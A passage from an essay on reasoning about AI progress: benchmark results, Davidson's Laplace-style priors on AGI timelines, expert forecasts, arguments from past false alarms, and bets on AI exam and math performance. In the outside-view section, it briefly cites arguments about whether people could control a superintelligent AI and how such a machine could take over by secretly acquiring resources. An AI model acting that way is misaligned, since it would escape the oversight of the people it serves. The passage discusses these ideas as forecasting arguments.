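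Sceptics can also credit a success to the harness rather than the model. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with a harness that people had built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score apparently owed more to the people who built the harness than to the model. But a minimal harness can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress long conversations.

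Astra scored 99.9% using a harness with similar features. These features contain no strategies for particular games, and TNW notes that any developer can use them. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the 99.9% as evidence of what Astra can do with a decent memory, and to use the 62.7% to compare it with other models. Either score refutes the claim that AI cannot learn games like these without instructions, but only the 99.9% comes close to refuting the claim that AI cannot learn them as well as people do.

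The most important reply is that a benchmark score is not the same as the ability it is supposed to measure. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 showed that o3 was intelligent, or that the benchmark was not a very suitable test of intelligence. ARC Prize similarly says of Astra that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. The gap between METR's time horizons and the tasks people give AI at work raises the same doubt.

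Sceptics are often right that solving the puzzles doesn't show that a machine is intelligent, but if so, machines' earlier failures to solve them were also poor evidence that they lacked intelligence.

### Moving the goalposts

Enthusiasts often complain that whenever a machine does something that critics said required intelligence, the critics decide that the task didn't require it. Turing expected this, and wrote that describing how a machine could do one of the things on his list will not impress people, because they will think that the method, being mechanical, "is really rather base".

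The complaint is partly right, because if a failure makes it less probable that a machine has an ability, a success has to make it more probable. But the two effects can be very unequal. Suppose that 95% of machines with the ability would pass a certain test, and so would 50% of machines without it. Failing then multiplies the odds that a machine lacks the ability by 10, while passing multiplies the odds that it has the ability by only 1.9. A critic can therefore treat GPT-2's failure to add three and five as strong evidence that GPT-2 lacks an ability, but has to accept GPT-3's success with such sums as at least weak evidence that GPT-3 has it.

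Sometimes a success also shows that people had misunderstood the task. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. It was then sensible to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, but a critic who had said that machines would never play championship chess should still have admitted the mistake.

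It helps if people say beforehand what a success would mean. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the ARC Prize Foundation said that even a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet also said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI. When scores rose, ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI. Whether or not its standard is right, the foundation did not change it after seeing the result.

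Enthusiasts also change the standards by which they judge machines. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison. It also describes Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publication, mostly in Astra's favour. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs.

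### Claims that still stood in late 2026

Some claims about what AI can't do still held in the autumn of 2026, though often in a narrower form than a few months earlier. No model in ARC Prize's report had fully solved ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness, and models had designed AI tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

Solving open problems in mathematics was another example. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test with 68 significant problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write a proof that a computer can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other leading models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved 5, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

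In September it was reasonable to conclude that AI rarely solves important open problems. In October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that they solved many of the benchmark's 68 problems at once. It is still true that no model in the original run solved more than 3% of the problems on the fixed budget. Future models will be harder to test on these problems because they may have read the solutions.

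Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that, as of July 2026, even the most impressive AI results in mathematics had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step for AI. This claim described only results up to that date. The October proofs may have changed the record, but mathematicians can tell whether they contain a new theory only by studying them.

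The mathematician Terence Tao has pointed out a weakness that may help explain this. In interviews published by Epoch AI, he says "current AIs" are very bad at learning from a failed approach and adjusting their strategy. One likely reason is that mathematicians publish their best proofs but not their failed attempts, so models have few failures to learn from. Because the claim is about current systems and comes with a reason, readers know to check it again once someone has trained a model on failed attempts with expert feedback. Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that the claim may already need rechecking.

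Some claims on Turing's list remain unrefuted for a different reason: people have not agreed on what would show that a machine enjoys strawberries and cream or has fallen in love. Until they do, no success can refute these claims, and there is no record of failed trials to support them either. Turing thought that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt would be idiotic.

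## Estimating the chance of general AI from its absence so far

Researchers have been trying to build a generally intelligent machine since the 1950s. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked how much people can learn from their lack of success so far. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a US funder of work on the risks of advanced AI. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

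Davidson imagined someone who has been in isolation since 1956 and receives one short update a year. The person learns how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He left out the rest of the evidence to find a starting point that people could then adjust.

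### Sixty-four failures under Laplace's rule

His first attempt used Laplace's rule of succession, counting each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which most people count as the beginning of AI research, as a trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the rule gives a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance of AGI in 2021. The formula for longer horizons gives a 65/81, or 80%, chance that AGI will not arrive in the 16 years after 2020, so the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

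Davidson thought this was too high. Laplace's uniform prior implies that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten, although very ambitious projects rarely succeed so quickly. Starting with such an optimistic prior makes the estimate too high even after 64 years without success.

The rule also gives different answers for different units of time, because it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however long that trial lasts. If a trial lasts two years, the chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% instead of 91%, and if it lasts a month, the chance is 99%.

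### Four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's method of updating but let the user choose four things that the simple calculation fixes.

Davidson estimated the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success on the first trial, from four reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contained only successes, he made a more cautious estimate of a 25% chance in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300 per year. Notable mathematical conjectures, for which he had the best data, have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, but he doubted that they were much like AGI. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, and how many such technologies researchers were trying to build in 2020. These suggested upper limits of about 1/130 and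 1/100. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures change the estimate. Laplace's rule gives the same answers as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real record. Davidson usually kept the one imaginary success but added more imaginary failures, so that one success and 299 failures give a first-trial probability of 1/300. In general, if the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, the chance on the next trial after *n* failures is

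1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

An estimate that starts at 1/100 with one virtual success falls to 1/200 after 100 failures. With ten virtual successes it falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson found the fall to 1/110 too small and the fall to 1/1,100 too large, and preferred between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

The start date determines how many failures to count. Davidson mostly used 1956, but also considered 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable. A sceptic could start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. This cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%, but it counts a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by the pace of technological progress, the period before 1956 added only 139 trials. With a first-trial probability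 of 1/300, this gave a 3.1% chance by 2036, compared with 4.2% for a 1956 start.

The last input is the definition of a trial. If effort is growing, as in the laboratory that doubled its tests every year, counting years understates how many attempts are still to come. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research as a trial. He set the first-trial probability so that, for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research, this method would give the same results as counting calendar years. He estimated that AI research was growing at about 11% a year, which raised his central estimate from 4% to 8%.

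He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system, which gave 15%. Computing was getting cheaper while developers were spending more on it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million to train, and he considered costs between $100 million and $100 billion for the largest system of 2036. Part of the increase to 15% came from giving more weight to a late start date.

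### The range from 1% to 18%

Davidson combined these versions by giving each an initial weight, then reducing the weight of any version under which AGI was likely by 2020. He also gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible.

| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 1956 (85% weight) or 2000 (15%) | 1956 (20% weight) or 2000 (80%) |
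| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on "AGI is impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Chance of AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He chose the weights by intuition and said that other people using his method would get different results. The 8% is therefore his judgment rather than a measurement, but the table shows which assumptions a much higher or lower figure would require.

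### Why the failures count for so little

Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence that it is unlikely by 2036. Someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/300 would have given 64 failures in a row an 82% chance, so the failures should hardly surprise them. Their estimate for the next year falls only from 1/300 to 1/364. The estimate of someone who started at 1/1,000 changes proportionally even less, to 1/1,064. That person gives AGI only a 1.5% chance of arriving by 2036, almost entirely because they started out expecting it to take centuries.

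As with the 70 trials discussed earlier, the failures are strong evidence that AGI is impossible only for someone who thought that success would otherwise be easy. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. After 64 failures, that probability rises to only 23% if they assume a first-trial probability of 1/300 when AGI is possible, but to 94% if they use Laplace's uniform prior instead. Davidson treats such large changes as a reason to reject high first-trial probabilities.

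### The calculation at the start of 2026

If 1956 counts as a trial, there had been 70 failed years by the start of 2026. Davidson's method counts 69, which makes almost no difference to the result. The table applies Davidson's formula to the 70 failed years, with one virtual success and each calendar year as a trial.

| First-trial probability | By end of 2036, as of end of 2020 | By end of 2036, as of start of 2026 | Next 16 years, as of start of 2026 |
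|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.1% | 8.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 has fallen by about a third in every row, mainly because 11 years are left instead of 16. The last column keeps the period at 16 years to show the effect of the additional failures alone. The shorter period accounts for about four-fifths of the fall under Laplace's rule and about 95% with a first-trial probability of 1/300.

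Davidson also calculated in 2021 that his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by the end of 2025. Reducing the estimate in proportion to the shorter period would only lower it to 5.5%. The rest of the fall probably comes from the versions that count research effort and computing power, since he expected both to grow quickly and so produce many more failed trials in those five years.

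### Objections to the model

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the report with diagrams. It gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but his central figure was 1/300 (0.33%), and 4% was his result for the whole period to 2036. A commenter on another copy of the post, *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, called the model useless, arguing that a "first trial" at building AGI had no clear meaning and that the chance of success could not have been the same every year.

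The reader argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have essentially no chance of complete success, and that success becomes almost inevitable once inventors have the prerequisites. Another commenter gave the electric light bulb as a counterexample, since Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials for his filament, each with a similar chance of working. The reader answered that Edison's search was a short period near the end of a much longer effort, and that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing a light bulb.

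Davidson's report has a good answer to the complaint about the first trial. He can choose the first-trial probability to fit a judgement about a longer period, such as a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years, so he does not need to identify a real first attempt. If he then changes the unit from years to months, there are more trials, each with a smaller chance of success, and his forecast stays almost the same.

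Davidson admits that a constant chance of success is unrealistic. To see how much this matters, he tried models in which researchers have to complete several independent tasks before they can build AGI. These models make early success much less likely. But when he kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, requiring 100 tasks raised his estimate for 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%, because the probability removed from the early years moved to later ones. This increase depends on keeping that 25%. Someone who thinks the tasks are so numerous and hard that a century would almost certainly be too short will get a much lower figure.

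The light bulb example also weakens the sceptic's argument from past failures. If AI researchers in 1960 had no chance of building AGI, their failure is no evidence about the chances of researchers who have what they lacked. The objection undermines Davidson's 8% estimate but supports his view that the failures are weak evidence.

Several academics reviewed the report before publication. The economist Robin Hanson, in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), complained about papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. He also feared that the model left out too many important details. In Davidson's basic model, AGI is most likely to arrive in the first year, and each later year is less likely than the one before. If the true probabilities form a hump, low at first and high later, the model might still give a reasonable median date, but its figures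 for unusually early arrival, such as the 8% for 2036, could be badly wrong. Davidson acknowledges that his method cannot express the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after.

Other reviewers objected to the precision of the result. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser thought a figure like 7.3%, the central estimate in the draft they read, hid the vagueness of the question and the arbitrary choices behind the answer. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern preferred a set of weighted probability distributions to a single probability, together with a decision rule that guards against serious regret.

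Davidson replied that he had started with the simplest version, and agreed that it was only one perspective. He also gave Halpern an example in which the decision rule matters. Suppose four of five equally weighted views hold that AGI is far off and the fifth holds that it is near. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far off, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. The expected payoff of investing is 0.6, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected payoff should not invest. Someone who wants to minimise their greatest possible regret should invest, because their regret could be as high as 2 if they don't but at most 1 if they do.

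### Current forecasts

Most current forecasts give AGI a much higher chance than Davidson did, though they define it differently. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked when most members of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047.

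Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. Davidson's central estimate does not reach 20% until 2100.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, are earlier still. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports that in February 2026 they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the definition behind such forecasts may be too strict, because it includes robotics, and too loose, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. People who forecast on Metaculus also seem to be unusually interested in AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave only a 25% chance of AGI by 2048.

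The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 by the research group AI Impacts. The respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions sound almost the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

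### The evidence that the count leaves out

Bayes' theorem shows how strong the other evidence must be to justify moving from Davidson's count to one of these forecasts. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the count at the start of 2026 gives a 3.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. To raise this to the panel's 20%, all the other evidence together must be about seven times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. To reach the Metaculus figure of 50% by 2033, the evidence must be about 46 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2033 as if it does not. These factors are rough because the definitions differ, but a factor of seven is much easier to defend than a factor of 46.

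Much of that evidence is about what AI systems can already do. The institute asked its panel about METR's time horizons as well as about AGI. When the survey opened, the best model could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Davidson's count will treat 2026 as one more failure unless somebody builds AGI before the year ends, regardless of this kind of progress.

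Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he now expects it in two to three years, partly because of progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% in November 2026, amid a series of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics, many of which independent experts had not yet checked. Both men work for a company that sells AI, and Hassabis has said he uses urgent language partly to make governments take the technology seriously.

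Other forecasters look at the causes of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits his March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He had expected four sources of improvement to continue until 2028: initial training, reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and better software around the model. He reports that all four have continued so far. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, adds the possibility that AI will speed up AI research.

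People who use this kind of evidence can change their minds in either direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* describes how Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures, moved their expected dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Someone who only counted the years without AGI would have become slightly more doubtful in both years, because only the arrival of AGI could raise their estimate.

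The count also requires people to agree that every trial so far has failed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small online survey from October 2026 in which 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said AGI already exists. The survey defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a lower standard than Davidson's, which covers "virtually any" task. Only 3.9% said nobody could ever build it.

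## Arguments from who was wrong before

Counting the years without AGI is an induction about machines. Many people make inductions about forecasters instead. They look at who was wrong last time and conclude that similar people are wrong now. Three arguments of this kind are common in debates about AI:

- People who raised alarms about earlier technologies were wrong, so people who are alarmed about AI are wrong.
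- People who said that machines would never do something were wrong, so people who say it now are wrong.
- People who said that machines would soon do everything were wrong, so people who say it now are wrong.

Some people who argue from past errors cite failed alarms about overpopulation, global cooling or coffee, while others cite failed sceptics, such as Comte on the stars or Newcomb on flying machines. The usual example of a failed enthusiast is Herbert Simon, who wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, though by 1985 they could do very little of it. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the essayist deBoer likewise cites the inflated hopes for the Human Genome Project as a reason to think today's predictions about AI are "very unlikely to come true".

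### The form they share

In each case someone places a present-day forecaster in a group of people who were wrong and infers that the forecaster is wrong too. The reference class problem arises again here, with people as the cases, because most forecasters belong to several groups. A researcher who warns that AI will soon be powerful and dangerous resembles both Simon and the people who raised false alarms, but she is also disagreeing with people who resemble Newcomb.

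Enthusiasts and sceptics can also both be wrong, because something that doesn't happen "within twenty years" may still happen later. Simon expected a computer to become chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Someone who concluded when his deadline passed in 1967 that computers would never beat the champion would have made a worse mistake than his. In 1965 he forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. If that forecast is wrong by the same factor of four, they will be able to do so in 2045. One case is no basis for a correction like that, but Simon's failure is a reason to add years to an enthusiast's date, and hardly any reason to say "never".

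### Which forecasts people remember

False alarms are easier to remember than true ones, because a false alarm makes a good story and an alarm that came true soon becomes an ordinary fact that people no longer think of as a forecast. Suppose 60 of 100 past alarms were false, and people remember half of those but only a tenth of the 40 true ones. They will remember 30 false alarms and 4 true ones, and conclude that 88% of alarms are false.

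Warnings that people act on are harder to judge, because a disaster that people prevent looks afterwards like one that was never coming. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about the habit of dismissing worried people as "doomsday prophets", includes a list by Will Petillo of four warnings that many experts supported, about overpopulation, the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war. Petillo counts only the overpopulation warning as false and thinks that people wholly or partly averted the other three disasters by acting on the warnings.

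He worked from memory, and four cases are too few to estimate a rate. His reading of the ozone case is sound, since scientists had identified the chemicals responsible and measured the ozone layer's thinning before most governments restricted them. It is much harder to say how likely a nuclear war would have been if nobody had worried about one.

### Alexander on the coffee argument

The blogger Scott Alexander has tried to find a good version of the false-alarm argument. He was prompted by a long social media thread with the argument that AI would be safe because people had once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He compares this to arguing that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish. But intelligent people kept giving him arguments like the coffee one, so he assumed they meant something better.

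People who argue from past false alarms may mean that most technologies turn out fine. Alexander rejects this reading because people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They may instead mean that the world has never ended, so predictions of its end have a terrible record. But most people who worried about overpopulation did not expect everyone to die, nobody expected coffee to end the world, and some predictions of mass death have come true.

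Alexander then noticed that he had once admired an argument of the same form. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI could be very dangerous, likes to recall that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than a day after the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. Alexander had taken this as a warning against being too sure that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is impossible.

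On reflection, he thinks one such case proves very little. It refutes anyone who claims to be 100% certain, but few people claim that. It also doesn't require anyone to be less confident, since someone sure of losing the lottery has no reason to reconsider on hearing that somebody once won.

A single example might instead remind listeners of many others, such as the panics about marijuana and violent video games. But listeners could as easily remember tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. The reminder supports the argument only if false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and somebody would have to show that they are. Alexander hesitates to demand such evidence because he suspects the same standard would rule out more than 90% of ordinary discussion.

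His last suggestion is that coffee is one small piece of evidence among many, as "Russia has good tanks" might be one reason among many to expect Russia to win a war. Its strength as evidence then depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose one person thinks 90% of alarms are false and another thinks 50% are. If somebody picks an alarm at random and it is false, the Bayes factor in favour of the first view is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Somebody who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whichever view is right, so the Bayes factor is 1.

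Alexander ended up unable to explain why the argument convinces anyone. He also notes that the fears about coffee had some basis. Kings worried that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and organising in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

He seems right about the single example. But some people who mention coffee probably have a better argument in mind, about how often alarms and promises in general come true.

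### The case for the outside view

Taking the outside view means judging a case by the record of similar cases and setting aside its own details. The main reason to do this is that nearly every alarm and every promise comes with persuasive details, so being persuaded is a poor guide to which ones are true. The economist Bryan Caplan takes this view of AI. In *AI Bet!*, he estimates that "at least 95%" of new technologies greatly overpromise and underdeliver. If he is right, someone who discounts every new technology without studying any of them will nearly always be correct.

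A commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* supports the outside view with an engineering argument: machines have flaws, and new ones tend to break when people first run them at full power. A machine that took over the world would have to start out badly outmatched, acquire resources in secret, and never suffer a fatal software fault. The commenter allows that this could happen but asks how anyone could be 90% sure of it. This is a much better argument than the one about coffee, because it rests on a feature that the earlier machines and the future one would share.

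AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, goes further and criticises the usual way of escaping such comparisons. The essay gives three examples:

| Sceptics' comparison | Usual reply |
|---|---|
| People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they can control AI. | Enslaved people had human goals and limited power, whereas a superintelligence would have neither. |
| Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly maximise anything, so AI need not either. | Enough intelligence would find things to maximise, and workarounds that nobody can foresee. |
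| Shortages of computing power keep AI from rapidly improving itself. | A system a step more capable than people would get around the shortages. |

In every case the reply is that a future system will be too powerful for the comparison to hold. AgentMa calls this premise "self-sealing". Past cases can't count against it because the future system doesn't belong to any past class, and present AI can't because the claim is about something that doesn't exist yet. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can estimate the risk at anywhere from 1% to 50%.

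The essay also argues that this kind of reasoning has a bad record. It quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who argued for years about questions such as whether Russia was unique. None of them anticipated the factors Patel considers far more relevant to economic development, such as dispersed knowledge and entrepreneurship. AgentMa adds that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair theorists should do even worse at predicting a system unlike any before it.

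The charge of being self-sealing is fair against anyone who can't name an observation that would change their mind, but it fits some of the essay's claims better than others. In May 2026 AgentMa wrote that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. METR's later report on Anthropic, though inconclusive, attributed most of the recent acceleration there to help from AI. Faster work at one laboratory is far from a machine that gets around every shortage. But a finding of no acceleration would have counted against the believers, so observations can bear on the claim.

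In a comment on *But AI is Different*, Luci, who claims to be an autonomous AI agent, replies to AgentMa that if nobody can confidently say AI is unlike past cases, nobody can confidently say it is like them either. Luci argues that grouping AI with coerced populations or past panics is a theoretical choice that the historical record does not determine. Luci concludes that people should be very uncertain, and that so much uncertainty is a reason for caution when the stakes are this high.

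Another commenter, Vivek S, thinks that past technologies can show how quickly AI is likely to spread through the economy, but not whether it will automate all intellectual work. Vivek's reason is that there is a much clearer way for AI to do that than there ever was for electricity or television. This seems the most useful of the replies because it gives a relevant difference between AI and earlier technologies.

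A similar dispute concerns *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually, at least at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies, because a slow transformation can still be unprecedented.

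### How a large group of forecasts turned out

Anecdotes about Simon and Newcomb cannot show how often forecasters are wrong, or in which direction. Finding out requires collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known and scoring all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It asked 172 questions of 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others superforecasters. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025.

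Some of these were about AI progress, including four about AI's results on particular tests. For those four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
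| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected much less progress than there was, and the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, expected the least. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65. The real factor is far smaller, because all four results reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

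The same forecasters overestimated green technology, so their record does not show that forecasters underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

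The institute also compared people with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule.

This is the best evidence for habitually predicting no change, but the institute's explanation also shows the rule's limits. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks fit neither description. People who expected some progress on them still expected too little, so predicting none must have been even less accurate. The rule's good average therefore came from the other questions.

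People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with the risk they assigned to human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that accuracy over a few years is so far little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

### Why betting on "no" can lose money

On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, most questions end with the answer "no". Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* cites the site's own figures of 73.3% "no" and 26.7% "yes". Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, wrote a program called Nothing Ever Happens that bets only on "no". Protos reports that the program keeps losing money.

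A "no" contract pays $1 if the event does not occur. If Crispin's program buys these contracts at an average of 75 cents and 73.3% of them pay out, it will be right nearly three times in four and still lose an average of 1.7 cents per contract. Other traders also know that most things don't happen, so the price already reflects it. To make money, a trader has to know which events are less likely than the price implies.

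The 73.3% also depends on the wording of the questions and the mix of subjects. If the site asks separately about each of ten candidates in an election, nine of the answers will be "no", although somebody is certain to win. In the data that *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) analyses, 42.5% of Polymarket's questions fall outside the standard categories, including questions about celebrity events, technology launches and internet jokes. The proportion of "no" answers across such a collection is a poor starting point for a question about AI.

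### Bets about AI

ChatGPT got a D on Caplan's autumn 2022 exam in labour economics. In January 2023, his estimate of 95% led him to bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 at even odds. Barnett wins if, by 30 January 2029, an AI of his choice gets an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterm exams.

Caplan had won many bets by then. A writer on Econlib had already reviewed them and would have expected him to win about 16 just because he took the more reasonable side, sometimes against people who predicted something unusual.

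Three months after the bet began, a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4. It scored 73 out of 100, and 60 was enough for an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he concluded. He didn't concede, but put his chance of winning at 10–15%.

Caplan at first suspected that GPT-4's training data included his blog post about an earlier exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes a better test, an exam for a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

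If an AI was as likely to get an A as a B on each exam in 2029, Barnett had about an 11% chance of winning the bet, which required at least five As out of six. After GPT-4 got its first A, Caplan put Barnett's chance at 85–90%. To justify that change, this one result had to be between 46 and 73 times as probable if Barnett was going to win as if he was not.

A technology can greatly overpromise and still pass exams, so Caplan's 95% may have been a good estimate of how often technologies overpromise, but not of how likely AI was to fail his exams. A reader of *AI Bet!* pointed out more generally that, on Caplan's own figures, someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

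The mathematician Daniel Litt lost a similar bet more quickly. In March 2025, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds. Litt bet that by 2030 no AI would write, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. At those odds, he would break even if the chance of such a paper was 25%.

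Litt conceded in August 2026, although no AI had yet written such a paper. Someone who only counted the months without one would have become more confident of winning. But Litt had been watching what the models could do, and OpenAI had just announced new results on several long-standing problems. He said that the models still lacked many human skills but had turned out not to need all of them.

Besiroglu and Barnett had themselves offered, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, to bet against people who expected very rapid progress, and both conceded in 2023. Anyone who concluded from this that they had poor judgement about AI would have been on the wrong side of the bet with Litt.

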